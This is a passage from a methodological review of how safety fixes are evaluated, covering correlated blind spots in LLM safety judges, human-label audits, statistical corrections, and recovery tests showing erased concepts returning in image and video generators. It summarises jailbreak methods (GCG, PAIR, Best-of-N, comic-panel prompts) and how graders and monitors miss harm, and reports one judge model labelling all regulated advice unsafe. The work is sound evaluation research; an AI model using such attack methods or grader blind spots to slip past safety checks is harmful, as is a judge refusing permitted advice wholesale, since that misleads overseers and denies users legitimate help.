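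A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model on the panel. In the legal benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

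### When every judge misses the same thing

For a safety fix, the misses that a whole panel shares matter most, but the correlations that Kohli measured mix all kinds of error.

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, measured only the misses. They took true statements from a fact-checking dataset and changed a number or a name in some of them. Three small judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families then decided whether each statement was true. The correlation between their misses was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names, so the three judges were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. All three accepted the same false statement more often than independent judges would have, 3 times as often for changed numbers and 18 times as often for changed names.

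A common precaution is to send an item to a person whenever the judges disagree. Zhou and Lin point out that this can't catch a miss that all the judges share, because they don't disagree about it. Unanimous acceptance of false statements fell to zero when the same three judges had a trusted reference text for each statement. This was a best case, because the references were known to be correct and relevant. Judges seldom have a text that settles whether an answer is harmful.

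There is less evidence from safety tasks, but it supports the same conclusion. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges on Chinese-language responses that presented harmful content in different formats. In one type of format, all seven judges missed most of the unsafe responses, so no voting rule could have corrected the result. Other failures affected only certain judges, and a panel could correct some of those.

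*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) combined models into groups of three and found that many of the groups' high-risk errors were unanimous. Averaging scores instead of counting votes also means that one lenient judge can raise the score of a dangerous answer. *aipsy-judge* (2026), on the psychological safety of chatbots, reports this for a reply that underreacted to a user's self-harm.

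### Disagreement between safety judges

Safety judges often disagree, but this does not necessarily show that they are independent. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), eight judges gave the same verdict on only 55.5 per cent of replies. Different judges rated Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the safest model.

But judges can disagree because they define harm differently. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six judges each decide whether GPT-4o mini's answers were safe. Pairs of judges agreed 92 per cent of the time on requests about violence and other overt harms, and 74 per cent of the time on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Two judges that each labelled 85 per cent of answers safe at random would still agree on about 75 per cent of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as CAPA does, was 0.60 for the overt harms and −0.04, slightly below chance,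 for regulated advice.

One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled most of the regulated advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. The other judges mostly accepted the advice. A majority vote would have overruled Haiku without settling whether its stricter standard was right, and the study had no human labels to compare the verdicts with. Making a panel more varied by adding a judge with a different standard may not make its verdicts more accurate.

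### An audit with a Llama judge and a Qwen judge

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used two judges "to mitigate circular bias from shared safety calibration". They tested 21 openly available models, including several from the Llama and Qwen families, and collected over 7.1 million responses. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B each labelled every response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

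The judges agreed closely on how often models refused harmless prompts, with a correlation of 0.990 across models and benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, a collection of prompts about social groups, they put the refusal rate at 8.61 and 8.71 per cent.

The correlation was only 0.356 for unsafe answers to toxic prompts. The Llama judge labelled 0.11 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe and the Qwen judge 1.12 per cent, ten times as many. ToxiGen has about 126,000 toxic prompts, so the Qwen judge flagged roughly 1,270 more answers than the Llama judge. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the judges disagreed mainly on answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning at the start.

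The lower figure came from the judge in the model's own family, as same-family leniency would predict. But the Llama judge gave an even lower rate, 0.01 per cent, to Qwen-2.5-7B, so its low rates were not limited to models in its own family. A crossed design, which compares both judges' rates for every model in the two families, would be a better test.

The audit's human check does not show which judge was right. One of the researchers reviewed 50 cases, described as disagreements between the judges, and sided with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. If the judges had disagreed in every case, the researcher could have sided with at most one of them each time, so the two counts would total no more than 50, but they total 88. The cases also came from XSTest, a benchmark on which the paper elsewhere reports perfect agreement between the judges. A sample of the 1,270 or so extra answers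 from ToxiGen would be more informative.

The paper's main analyses use only the Llama judge. Comparing it with the second judge showed that the choice of judge hardly affects the refusal results but greatly affects the harm results.

### A result that held under four graders

Sometimes changing the judge barely changes the measured harm. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a filter for chat models called LADE. Before the model answers, LADE examines the probabilities the model gives to possible first tokens, and blocks the request if their pattern is close to the one produced by known harmful requests.

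The main grader was Qwen3Guard-4B, a model trained to classify unsafe content. Lee and colleagues repeated the grading with three other safety classifiers: WildGuard-7B, Granite-Guardian-4.1-8B and a HarmBench classifier based on Llama 2. Each agreed with Qwen3Guard on between 84.8 and 91.2 per cent of 467 responses to harmful requests. Yet the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer stayed between 1.96 and 2.82 per cent under all four classifiers.

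This is good evidence that a quirk of Qwen3Guard did not cause the low rate. It also rules out a large effect from Qwen3Guard belonging to the same family as the Qwen models tested, unless the other three graders happened to be equally lenient.

However, the range is narrow partly because of the type of fix. In a test on three of the chat models, LADE blocked 2,347 of 2,499 harmful requests, or 93.9 per cent. A blocked request gets no answer from the model, so even a grader that marked every remaining answer as harmful would have reported a rate of only 6.1 per cent. A fix that changes what the model writes leaves far more answers to grade, so the graders' verdicts could differ much more. The four-grader range also covers only the rate with LADE switched on. To test the size of the reduction in the same way, we would need all four graders' rates with LADE switched off.

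The four judges could also agree because they share a blind spot. LADE let through some harmful requests, including one for help convincing children that phones cause cancer and several for overconfident financial forecasts. Lee and colleagues attribute these failures to safety training that concentrates on explicit harms, so the probabilities that LADE reads barely reflect indirect ones. Graders trained mainly on explicit harms could overlook the resulting answers too, and the range of their estimates would then stay narrow even though the true rate was higher.

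### Reading and reporting a panel's verdict

As with the rescored images, changing the judge shows how much a result depends on the judge, but not how many harmful answers every judge missed. If the measured harm barely changes, the result is probably not due to one judge's peculiarities, such as leniency towards models from its own family.

An average hides how much the judges differ. For Llama-3.1-8B in the refusal audit, the two rates differ tenfold, and their average of about 0.6 per cent matches neither judge's rate. Giving both rates lets readers see the difference.

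Reporting each judge's flag rate separately does not show whether the judges flagged the same answers. If three judges flag 18, 25 and 40 answers out of 1,000, the number flagged by at least one of them could be anything from 40 to 83. A paper can report that number alongside the majority count. The main worry after a safety fix is that the judges all miss the same bad answers, so the answers that only one judge flagged are a sensible place for people to start reading.

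Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement between judges, since the corrected figure can mislead when nearly every answer gets the same label.

The report should also include the judges' instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one Claude Sonnet judge 12 versions of its prompt, and the measured rate of harmful answers varied by up to 24.2 percentage points. Spreading the prompts over three judge models gave nearly the same range, 25.0 points, although that comparison did not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt. Judges from several companies may all make the same mistake if they are given the same flawed rule.

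Kohli recommends publishing the effective number of judges and treating results with caution when that number is less than half the panel's size. In the language-inference tests, the estimate became stable after about 200 to 300 labelled items. For a safety fix, a useful estimate would be based only on the judges' misses, so the labelled items would have to be harmful answers from the fixed model, including ones the whole panel passed. If the fix works well, a team may have to read thousands of answers to find that many.

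## Checking graders against human labels

In two 2026 audits, people labelled thousands of outputs that safety judges had scored. Both times, the judges' scores indicated more harm than the human labels did. These errors made the tested models look less safe, which is the opposite of what happens in a circular evaluation.

### Judges that report too much harm

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined how well judges recognise a successful attack on a chat model. The researchers tried five attacks on four openly available models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. Direct prompting, the simplest attack, sends the unchanged request many times. GCG adds a string of characters found by an automated search, and GCG-REINFORCE guides that search with a judge's scores. PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request repeatedly. Best-of-N makes random changes to individual characters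 and collects up to 10,000 answers per request.

People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The StrongREJECT judge had already flagged every one of these answers, but people found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22 per cent. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

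The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful. When the models were prompted directly, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45 per cent of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58 per cent of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. For Llama-3.1-8B, another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful answer above a harmless one 64 per cent of the time under the GCG attack and 48 per cent under the GCG-REINFORCE attack, where guessing would give 50. Answers from smaller models were slightly harder to judge. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57 per cent in one place and 53 in another.

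The audit had people label only the 2,746 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, so these figures don't measure how often judges are wrong across everything a chat model writes. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would have called all of these answers harmful and scored exactly 50 per cent, however well it recognised ordinary refusals. The audit also can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed. The researchers didn't label the answers it passed because most were refusals, and they decided that reading them would use up their budget.

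Even rare false alarms can make an attack look successful, because evaluators usually count a request as broken if the judge flags any of the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, an attack that collects 10,000 harmless answers has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its flags that were correct. In the comparison they highlight, Best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least.

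They also recommend collecting several flagged answers before counting a request as broken. If 22 per cent of flags are right and the flags are independent, the chance that the model produced something harmful is 22 per cent after one flag and 71 per cent after five.

False alarms overstate how much harm a model produces, and they can also exaggerate the effect of a fix. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 answers, of which 220 are harmful. If a fix turns the other 780 into plain refusals and leaves the harmful ones alone, the judge's count falls by 78 per cent while the true amount of harm stays the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test models with added defences, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

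In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) audited judges on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Their main attack puts a request in the blank speech bubble of a three-panel comic and asks the model to continue the story. Two people labelled each of 2,869 outputs from 20 models, and a third settled disagreements.

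Of these outputs, 1,435 were responses to harmless requests on sensitive topics. People found 45 of them harmful, while the judges flagged 352. The published error rates for the judges' majority vote imply that only 26 of the 352 flags were correct and that the judges missed the other 19 harmful outputs. According to Tan and colleagues, the judges overreacted to sensitive words and overlooked subtle harm presented as information. The judges did better on harmful requests, where they wrongly flagged 10.0 per cent of the harmless outputs and missed 18.3 per cent of the harmful ones.

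On harmless requests, the judges reported nearly eight times as much harm as people found, yet still missed 42 per cent of the real harm. A judge that overcounts harm overall can still have blind spots.

### A check that flagged nothing

Another audit found the opposite error, though not because of a shared blind spot. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check for failed conversations flagged none of 100 conversations in which reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Most of the agent's recurring faults concerned service quality, such as losing track of what was in the cart, but they also included mishandled allergies.

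The agent's language-model judge had flagged many problems of this kind. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmation or the cart ended up under brand voice. The check that decided whether a conversation had failed used only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, not the judge's scores. Using an unrelated judge with the same form would have made no difference, but reading the existing judge's notes would have revealed many of the defects.

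### Correcting a measured rate

If people label some of the outputs that a grader has scored, their labels give estimates of its sensitivity and its specificity, which is the share of harmless outputs that it correctly passes. A measured rate of harm combines correct flags with false alarms:

measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

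true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the formula applied earlier to Qwen's labels, written with specificity instead of the false alarm rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language-model judges.

They also worked out when a judge's errors push a score up and when they push it down. Applied to harm, the measured share is too high if the true share is below

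false alarm rate / (false alarm rate + miss rate)

and too low if the true share is above it. For the judges in the comic study, with a false alarm rate of 23.4 per cent on harmless requests and a miss rate of 42.2, the threshold is about 36 per cent. Only 3.1 per cent of those outputs were harmful, so the judges exaggerated the harm. A grader that almost never raises a false alarm has a threshold near zero, and its measured share will nearly always be too low. Whether a grader flatters a model therefore depends on how much harm there is to find as well as on the grader.

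Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula does not work for a check that flags nothing, because there is no measured rate to scale up. It can also give a negative answer when the measured share is below the false alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct GPT-5.4's judgements of whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. GPT-5.4's specificity was 96.8 per cent, so the researchers treated any measured share below the false alarm rate of 3.2 per cent as zero.

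Corrections like this are still unusual. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluations either treat a judge's verdicts as correct or adjust them by rules of thumb. It proposes a method that accounts for the judge's error rates and can allow them to differ between groups of outputs.

### Why the labels must come from the fixed model

In the running example of 1,000 outputs, the grader's count fell from 360 to 18, with no false alarms. If a team corrects both counts with the grader's original sensitivity of 90 per cent, it gets 360 / 0.9 = 400 harmful outputs before the fix and 18 / 0.9 = 20 after it. The first number is right, but the second should be 158. The correction leaves the measured fall at 95 per cent, because dividing both counts by the same number does not change their ratio.

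The team would need labels on the fixed model's outputs to discover that the sensitivity had dropped to about 11 per cent.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the formula remains valid when the labelled outputs differ from the ones being scored. Their proof assumes that the grader's error rates depend only on whether an output is right or wrong, not on which model wrote it. A fix that shifts harmful outputs toward kinds the grader tends to miss violates that assumption, because the grader's error rate on harmful outputs rises after the fix.

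Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead by each method:

| Method | Estimated lead (percentage points) | 95% interval |
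|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the result worse than no correction. With separate error rates, the formula avoided a confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful. This was because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, and such a small denominator magnifies every error in the estimates.

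The comic study's figures allow a similar check on safety data. On harmless requests, the judges flagged 24.5 per cent of outputs. With error rates from those same outputs, the formula gives the correct figure, about 3 per cent. With error rates from harmful requests, it gives (24.5 − 10.0) / (81.7 − 10.0), or about 20 per cent. Using error rates from a different type of request made the corrected figure more than six times too high, even though the judges and the tested models were the same.

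When a fix has lowered a grader's sensitivity, directly counting the harmful outputs it missed is more reliable than dividing its detections by an estimate of that sensitivity. In the running example, dividing the 18 detections by an estimate of 8 per cent instead of 11 would give 225 harmful outputs, and dividing by 15 per cent would give 120. A team could instead read a random 200 of the 982 outputs that the grader passed. On average, about 29 of those 200 would be harmful.

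Scaling 29 out of 200 up to 982 gives about 142, and adding the 18 detections gives 160, close to the true number of 158. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 120 to 200, or a fall of 50 to 70 per cent, so 200 labels are enough to rule out the measured fall of 95 per cent. If the team had found no harm in the 200 outputs, it could have been 95 per cent confident that at most about 15 of the 982 were harmful.

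### Combining a few human labels with many automated ones

Prediction-powered inference, the most accurate method in Fiedler's biology test, uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of automated ones. It does not need the grader's sensitivity or specificity. In its basic form,

estimate = grader's rate on many outputs + average of (human label − grader's label) on a random few

where each label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. In the running example, the grader flags 1.8 per cent of the fixed model's outputs. Suppose people label a random 200 of all 1,000 and find 28 harmful outputs that the grader passed. The average difference is 28 / 200, or 14 percentage points, and the estimate is 1.8 + 14.0 = 15.8 per cent, which is the true share. A false alarm would count as −1 and bring the estimate down.

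*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average for any number of labels, as long as the labelled outputs come from the same source as the rest. A team therefore can't reuse labels from before the fix.

When a grader's verdicts have little to do with the human labels, the basic form can be less precise than ignoring the grader. A refined version weights the verdicts by how closely they follow the labels. If the verdicts don't follow the labels at all, their weight is zero and the estimate is the average human label. Fiedler used the refined version, which got the direction of Gemma's lead right but still made the lead three times too large.

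### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much human labelling a judge can replace. They considered every method that is right on average and uses a random sample of human labels together with any number of automated verdicts. Compared with using human labels alone, such a method can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most

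1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1.33, so 1,000 labels could be cut to 750. Collecting more automated verdicts cannot raise the limit.

Their main theorem covers judges that are no more capable than the model they score. It assumes that the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its own task. Under these conditions, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most two and the judge can save at most half the labels.

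In a safety test, the model succeeds when its output is safe. If a fixed model gives safe answers 98 per cent of the time, a judge that agrees with people on 97 per cent of those answers can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The better a fix works, the more accurate a judge has to be to reduce the number further.

In the running example, the grader could reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of 6.4 before the fix, but by a factor of only 1.1 afterwards. The theorem's condition isn't met in either case, though it is nearly met after the fix, when the grader's accuracy (86.0 per cent) is only slightly higher than the share of outputs that are safe (84.2 per cent). Although the condition isn't met, the grader's low sensitivity keeps the reduction after the fix far below a factor of two.

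Those percentages also show why agreement with people is a poor measure of a safety grader. A grader that passed every output from the fixed model would agree with people 84.2 per cent of the time without finding any harm. The grader in the example finds some harm but agrees with people only 1.8 percentage points more often.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose the better of two chat answers, it was always below two. Savings can be larger when judging is much easier than the task itself. For example, recognising a gun in a picture may be easier than drawing one, though a judge that shares the generator's blind spots might lose some of that advantage.

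### Weaknesses of human labels

All these methods treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree about harm. In the comic study, the two annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.75 out of a possible 1. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers bought 4,272 labels from an outside company. They checked 90 and agreed with 95 per cent of those.

When harm is rare, a 5 per cent error rate can greatly inflate the count of harmful outputs. If reviewers mislabelled 5 per cent of both the harmful and the harmless outputs in the running example, they would report about 192 harmful outputs instead of 158. If only ten of the 1,000 outputs were harmful, they would report about 59. A second reading of every output marked harmful would remove many of these mistakes with little extra work.

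Some disagreements can't be settled by adding annotators. In Kohli's language-inference datasets, the 100 people who labelled each item sometimes split almost evenly among the three answers. People also tend to make the same mistakes. The human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters on these datasets, by the same measure that put the nine model judges at 2.2 to 2.5.

Labels also depend on the definition of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance as harmful and told annotators to consider whether the model was trying to help, not whether its instructions would work. Malicious code that wouldn't run could therefore count as harmful. A judge whose rule counts only usable instructions as harmful would pass that code, and the audit would record a miss even though the judge had followed its rule.

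Judging compliance instead of accuracy lets people without technical training do the labelling, but only experts can recognise some harms. A general annotator might pass a chemistry answer that reads like a textbook and shows no sign of bad intent, but that a chemist would recognise as dangerous. Dorner and colleagues note that their results also apply to crowdworkers. If the workers' majority verdict is less accurate than the model being tested, the workers are another imperfect grader, and their labels can replace at most half the expert labels.

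Experts are expensive and hard to bring back. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, considers human evaluation the best way to assess open-ended work but warns that a new group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Once the original experts are unavailable, adding a newer model means repeating the whole study. This is a problem for safety fixes because each new version needs its own labels. Mixing the old outputs in with the new ones would at least show whether the second group is stricter than the first.

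Reading harmful material can also distress the people who label it. Tan and colleagues limited how much their annotators saw each day, offered mental-health support and let them skip individual items. These protections are sensible, but if annotators skip the most disturbing outputs, the labelled sample contains too little of the worst harm. Reporting how many items annotators skipped, and how the grader scored those items, would show how much of the worst harm might be missing.

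Finally, reviewers who see the grader's verdict first may go along with it. Suppose that in the running example they see the word "safe" beside each of the 200 unflagged outputs and accept it for half of the harmful ones. They would find about 14 harmful outputs instead of 29. The estimated total would drop from about 160 to 87, and the fix would appear to remove 78 per cent of the harm instead of about 60. The human check would then share part of the grader's blind spot. To prevent this, a team can hide the verdicts and mix flagged and unflagged outputs in random order, so that reviewers can't guess what the grader decided.

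## Checks by recovery tests and by recorded outcomes

Disputes over labels matter less when a test doesn't depend on a grader's judgment of a model's ordinary outputs. A recovery test checks whether a model can still produce an erased concept after further training or when given an unusual input. For AI agents, a program can check what happened to files, accounts and messages. Both kinds of test reduce the need for a grader's judgment, but neither always removes it.

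### Two accounts of erasure

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which an image generator might stop drawing golf balls. In guidance-based avoidance, the words "golf ball" no longer steer the generator towards pictures of golf balls, but it could still draw one if something else steered it there. In destruction-based removal, the words still steer the generator the same way, but pictures of golf balls have become so unlikely that it draws something similar instead, such as another kind of ball.

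If the fix works by avoidance, the right input should bring the concept back, and the pictures that replace it should vary. If the fix works by destruction, most inputs should fail to bring the concept back, the replacement should be consistent, and related concepts should be damaged more.

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three art styles. The methods included UCE and two versions of ESD, one that retrains only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) and one that retrains more of the U-Net (ESD-u). RECE repeats a closed-form edit to remove text vectors that could regenerate the concept. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains against them. Gradient ascent trains the generator to do worse on pictures of the concept. Task Vector trains a copy of the generator to draw the concept better, then moves the original's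 weights in the opposite direction.

They then tried to recover the concepts in several ways. They learned a new text vector from example pictures, and separately ran an automated search for adversarial prompts. In another test, they had the original model begin a picture and the erased model finish it. They also tried adding random noise at each step so that the generator explored more widely. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased concept, and the last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts that the method was meant to keep.

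| Method | Prompt naming the concept | Learned vector | Adversarial prompt | Finishing a picture after 10 of 50 steps | Added noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
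| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful on ordinary prompts. The recovery tests show differences between them, broadly as the two accounts predict. UCE and both versions of ESD behave as if they avoid the erased concept, and gradient ascent behaves as if it destroys it. The methods that resisted recovery best also did the most damage to other concepts. That damage may explain part of their resistance, since a generator that draws everything badly will also draw the erased concept badly.

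No single test was enough. RECE held up well against adversarial prompts but not against learned vectors. STEREO did well on both tests, which resemble the search used in its training, but worse when it had to complete a picture. A fix's training can therefore resemble a recovery test, just as a fix can share representations with its grader. In some cases, adding noise brought back a church after both the learned vector and the adversarial prompt had failed to do so.

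The noise test's result is less clear than its figures suggest. The test generated 24 images per prompt, and CLIP chose the one closest to the concept. Sampling with an ordinary amount of randomness had already recovered the concept in 18.3 per cent of images for UCE, so extra noise and the choice among 24 images added only 3.6 percentage points. Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that noise gives an erased concept some chance of returning, but the proof assumes that traces of the concept remain in the model, which the test is supposed to establish.

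### Inputs that carry the concept with them

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and dogs, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then compared three kinds of input: text prompts, vectors learned from example pictures, and inverted pictures, made by running the generator backwards to find the starting noise that would reproduce a given image. The table shows how often the erased object appeared. On ordinary prompts, the original model produced the object 96.1 per cent of the time.

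| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the object | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Vector learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Vector learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Picture inverted with the original model, no text | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Picture inverted with the erased model, no text | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

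Receler trains against adversarial prompts, and neither such prompts nor vectors learned on the original model weakened it. Vectors learned on the erased model did weaken it, and inverted pictures used without a text prompt weakened it more.

The high rates for inverted pictures are weak evidence that the model remembers the object. Running a generator backwards and then forwards should roughly reproduce almost any picture, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the inverted noise already contains information about the concept. The result of their remedy also supports this interpretation. Replacing the part of the half-finished image linked to the object with fresh noise cut ESD's rate from 92.9 to 35.1 per cent without retraining the model.

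The test still matters in practice because image-editing software uses inversion. Someone who uses an erased model to edit a photograph of an airplane may well get an airplane back, though they already had a picture of one.

Learned vectors raise a milder version of the same problem. Xie and colleagues used them to test text-to-video models, kept the weights frozen, and argued that anything recovered must come from information already in those weights. The weights certainly supply most of what is recovered. But the vector also holds some information from the example videos, and the technique's original purpose was to make a frozen generator draw new things, such as a particular pet. With such a vector, a model might draw an erased object by combining features of things it was meant to keep.

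In these tests, recovery depended on how deeply the fix had changed the model. On the smaller CogVideoX model, the nudity rate measured by NudeNet was 56.1 per cent before erasure. Negative prompting, which only adds unwanted terms to the input, cut the rate to 42.8 per cent, and the learned vector brought it back to 56.2. A method that retrained weights cut the rate to 19.6 per cent, and the vector raised it only to 28.9.

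A search for adversarial prompts on the same retrained model raised the rate only from 19.6 to 20.5 per cent. A team that ran only this test would have concluded that almost nothing was recoverable. Xie and colleagues similarly note that if their own test fails to recover a concept, the erasure has withstood that kind of probing, but the concept may still be in the model.

### Concepts that return after further training

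In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which objects had been erased and retrained them for a few minutes. One method used pictures of the erased object, and the other reversed ESD's training objective. A classifier recognised the ten objects in 74.9 per cent of the original model's images.

| Erasure method | After erasure | After training on pictures | After reversing ESD's objective |
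|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

(The paper's text gives the last UCE figure as 59.03 per cent, but the ten results in its table average 48.8.)

These rates show that the erasure is easy to undo. They are weaker evidence that the model had kept the concept, because the training could have taught it again. The first approach supplied pictures of the object. For the second, the paper does not make clear whether the training signal came from the erased model or from the original, which still had the concept. A useful control would be a generator that had never learned to draw a French horn. If it needed far more training than the erased model to draw one, that would be good evidence that the erased model had kept some of the concept.

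*Erased but Recoverable* largely avoids this problem by training on something else. Its researchers took erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned them on four pictures of a dog, as a user might do to get pictures of a pet. They then used ordinary prompts for the erased concept. These are the results for DreamBooth, one of three common fine-tuning methods in *Erased but Recoverable*:

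| Erasure method | Guns, before → after | Nudity, before → after | Van Gogh, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 44% → 50% | 2% → 8% |
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 28% → 54% | 2% → 2% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% → 14% | 2% → 30% | 2% → 8% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 12% → 14% | 8% → 10% |
| SHACE (the paper's method) | 0% → 6% | 2% → 6% | 0% → 4% |

The dog pictures contained no guns, so the guns that reappeared must have come from knowledge the model had kept. Their return is better evidence of hidden knowledge than a return after retraining on the concept itself, even though it happens much less often. It is also closer to what an ordinary user might encounter, since the user need not be looking for the concept.

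SHACE leaves unchanged the parts of the U-Net's attention layers that fine-tuning tends to preserve. To find them, the researchers fine-tuned models on subjects that included dogs, using the same three methods as in the main test. That overlap could have favoured SHACE, but it doesn't seem to explain its low rates. When they fine-tuned on a person or a vase, or used two methods that weren't used to build SHACE, the rate for guns was 4 per cent each time.

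Sometimes an erased concept returns without any attack or retraining. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) erased broad categories and then prompted for members of them. After they erased "vehicle", for example, a prompt for a car or a red car could still produce an image of one. Across six categories, such prompts bypassed the erasure more than 80 per cent of the time. A recovery test that needs access to a model's weights shows only that the ability remains, whereas this test shows that prompts anybody might type can bring it out.

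### The grader at the end of a recovery test

A recovery test still needs a grader to decide whether the concept came back, and researchers usually use the same kinds of grader for this as for ordinary outputs.

| Study | Final grader |
|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | ResNet-50 for objects, CLIP ViT-B/32 for styles |
| Liu and Zhang | ResNet-50 for objects, CLIP for styles |
| Weng and colleagues | GroundingDINO, a detector that looks for objects named in text |
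| *Erased but Recoverable* | CLIP ViT-L/14 for guns, NudeNet for nudity, a style classifier for Van Gogh |
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-50 for objects, NudeNet for nudity, ArcFace for faces, with CLIP and human raters as further checks |
| Saha and colleagues | CLIP and three vision-language models |

The closest overlap is in the gun test, where CLIP ViT-L/14 grades a generator that uses the same model's text encoder. A shared blind spot would make the erasure look more durable than it is. ESD's rise from 2 to 24 per cent is still good evidence that guns came back, unless CLIP often detected guns that weren't there. SHACE's 6 per cent is less certain, because CLIP might have missed guns that would raise the figure.

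A false alarm can instead make a concept seem to return when it hasn't, as NudeNet's did in the VisualErase tests. The definition of nudity also matters. *Erased but Recoverable* counts an image as a failure if NudeNet detects any of nine kinds of exposure, including feet, armpits and bellies, so some of the increase after fine-tuning could come from bare feet. Armpits, bellies and feet made up 55 per cent of NudeNet's detections in the videos that Xie and colleagues made with the smaller CogVideoX model before erasure.

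Their human raters did not always confirm the detector's result. On the larger CogVideoX model with negative prompting, the learned vector raised NudeNet's nudity rate from 47.1 to 61.8 per cent, but the average human score fell slightly, from 1.42 to 1.31. On another model, where the fix was SAFREE, the human score rose from 0.70 to 1.27, about its level before erasure.

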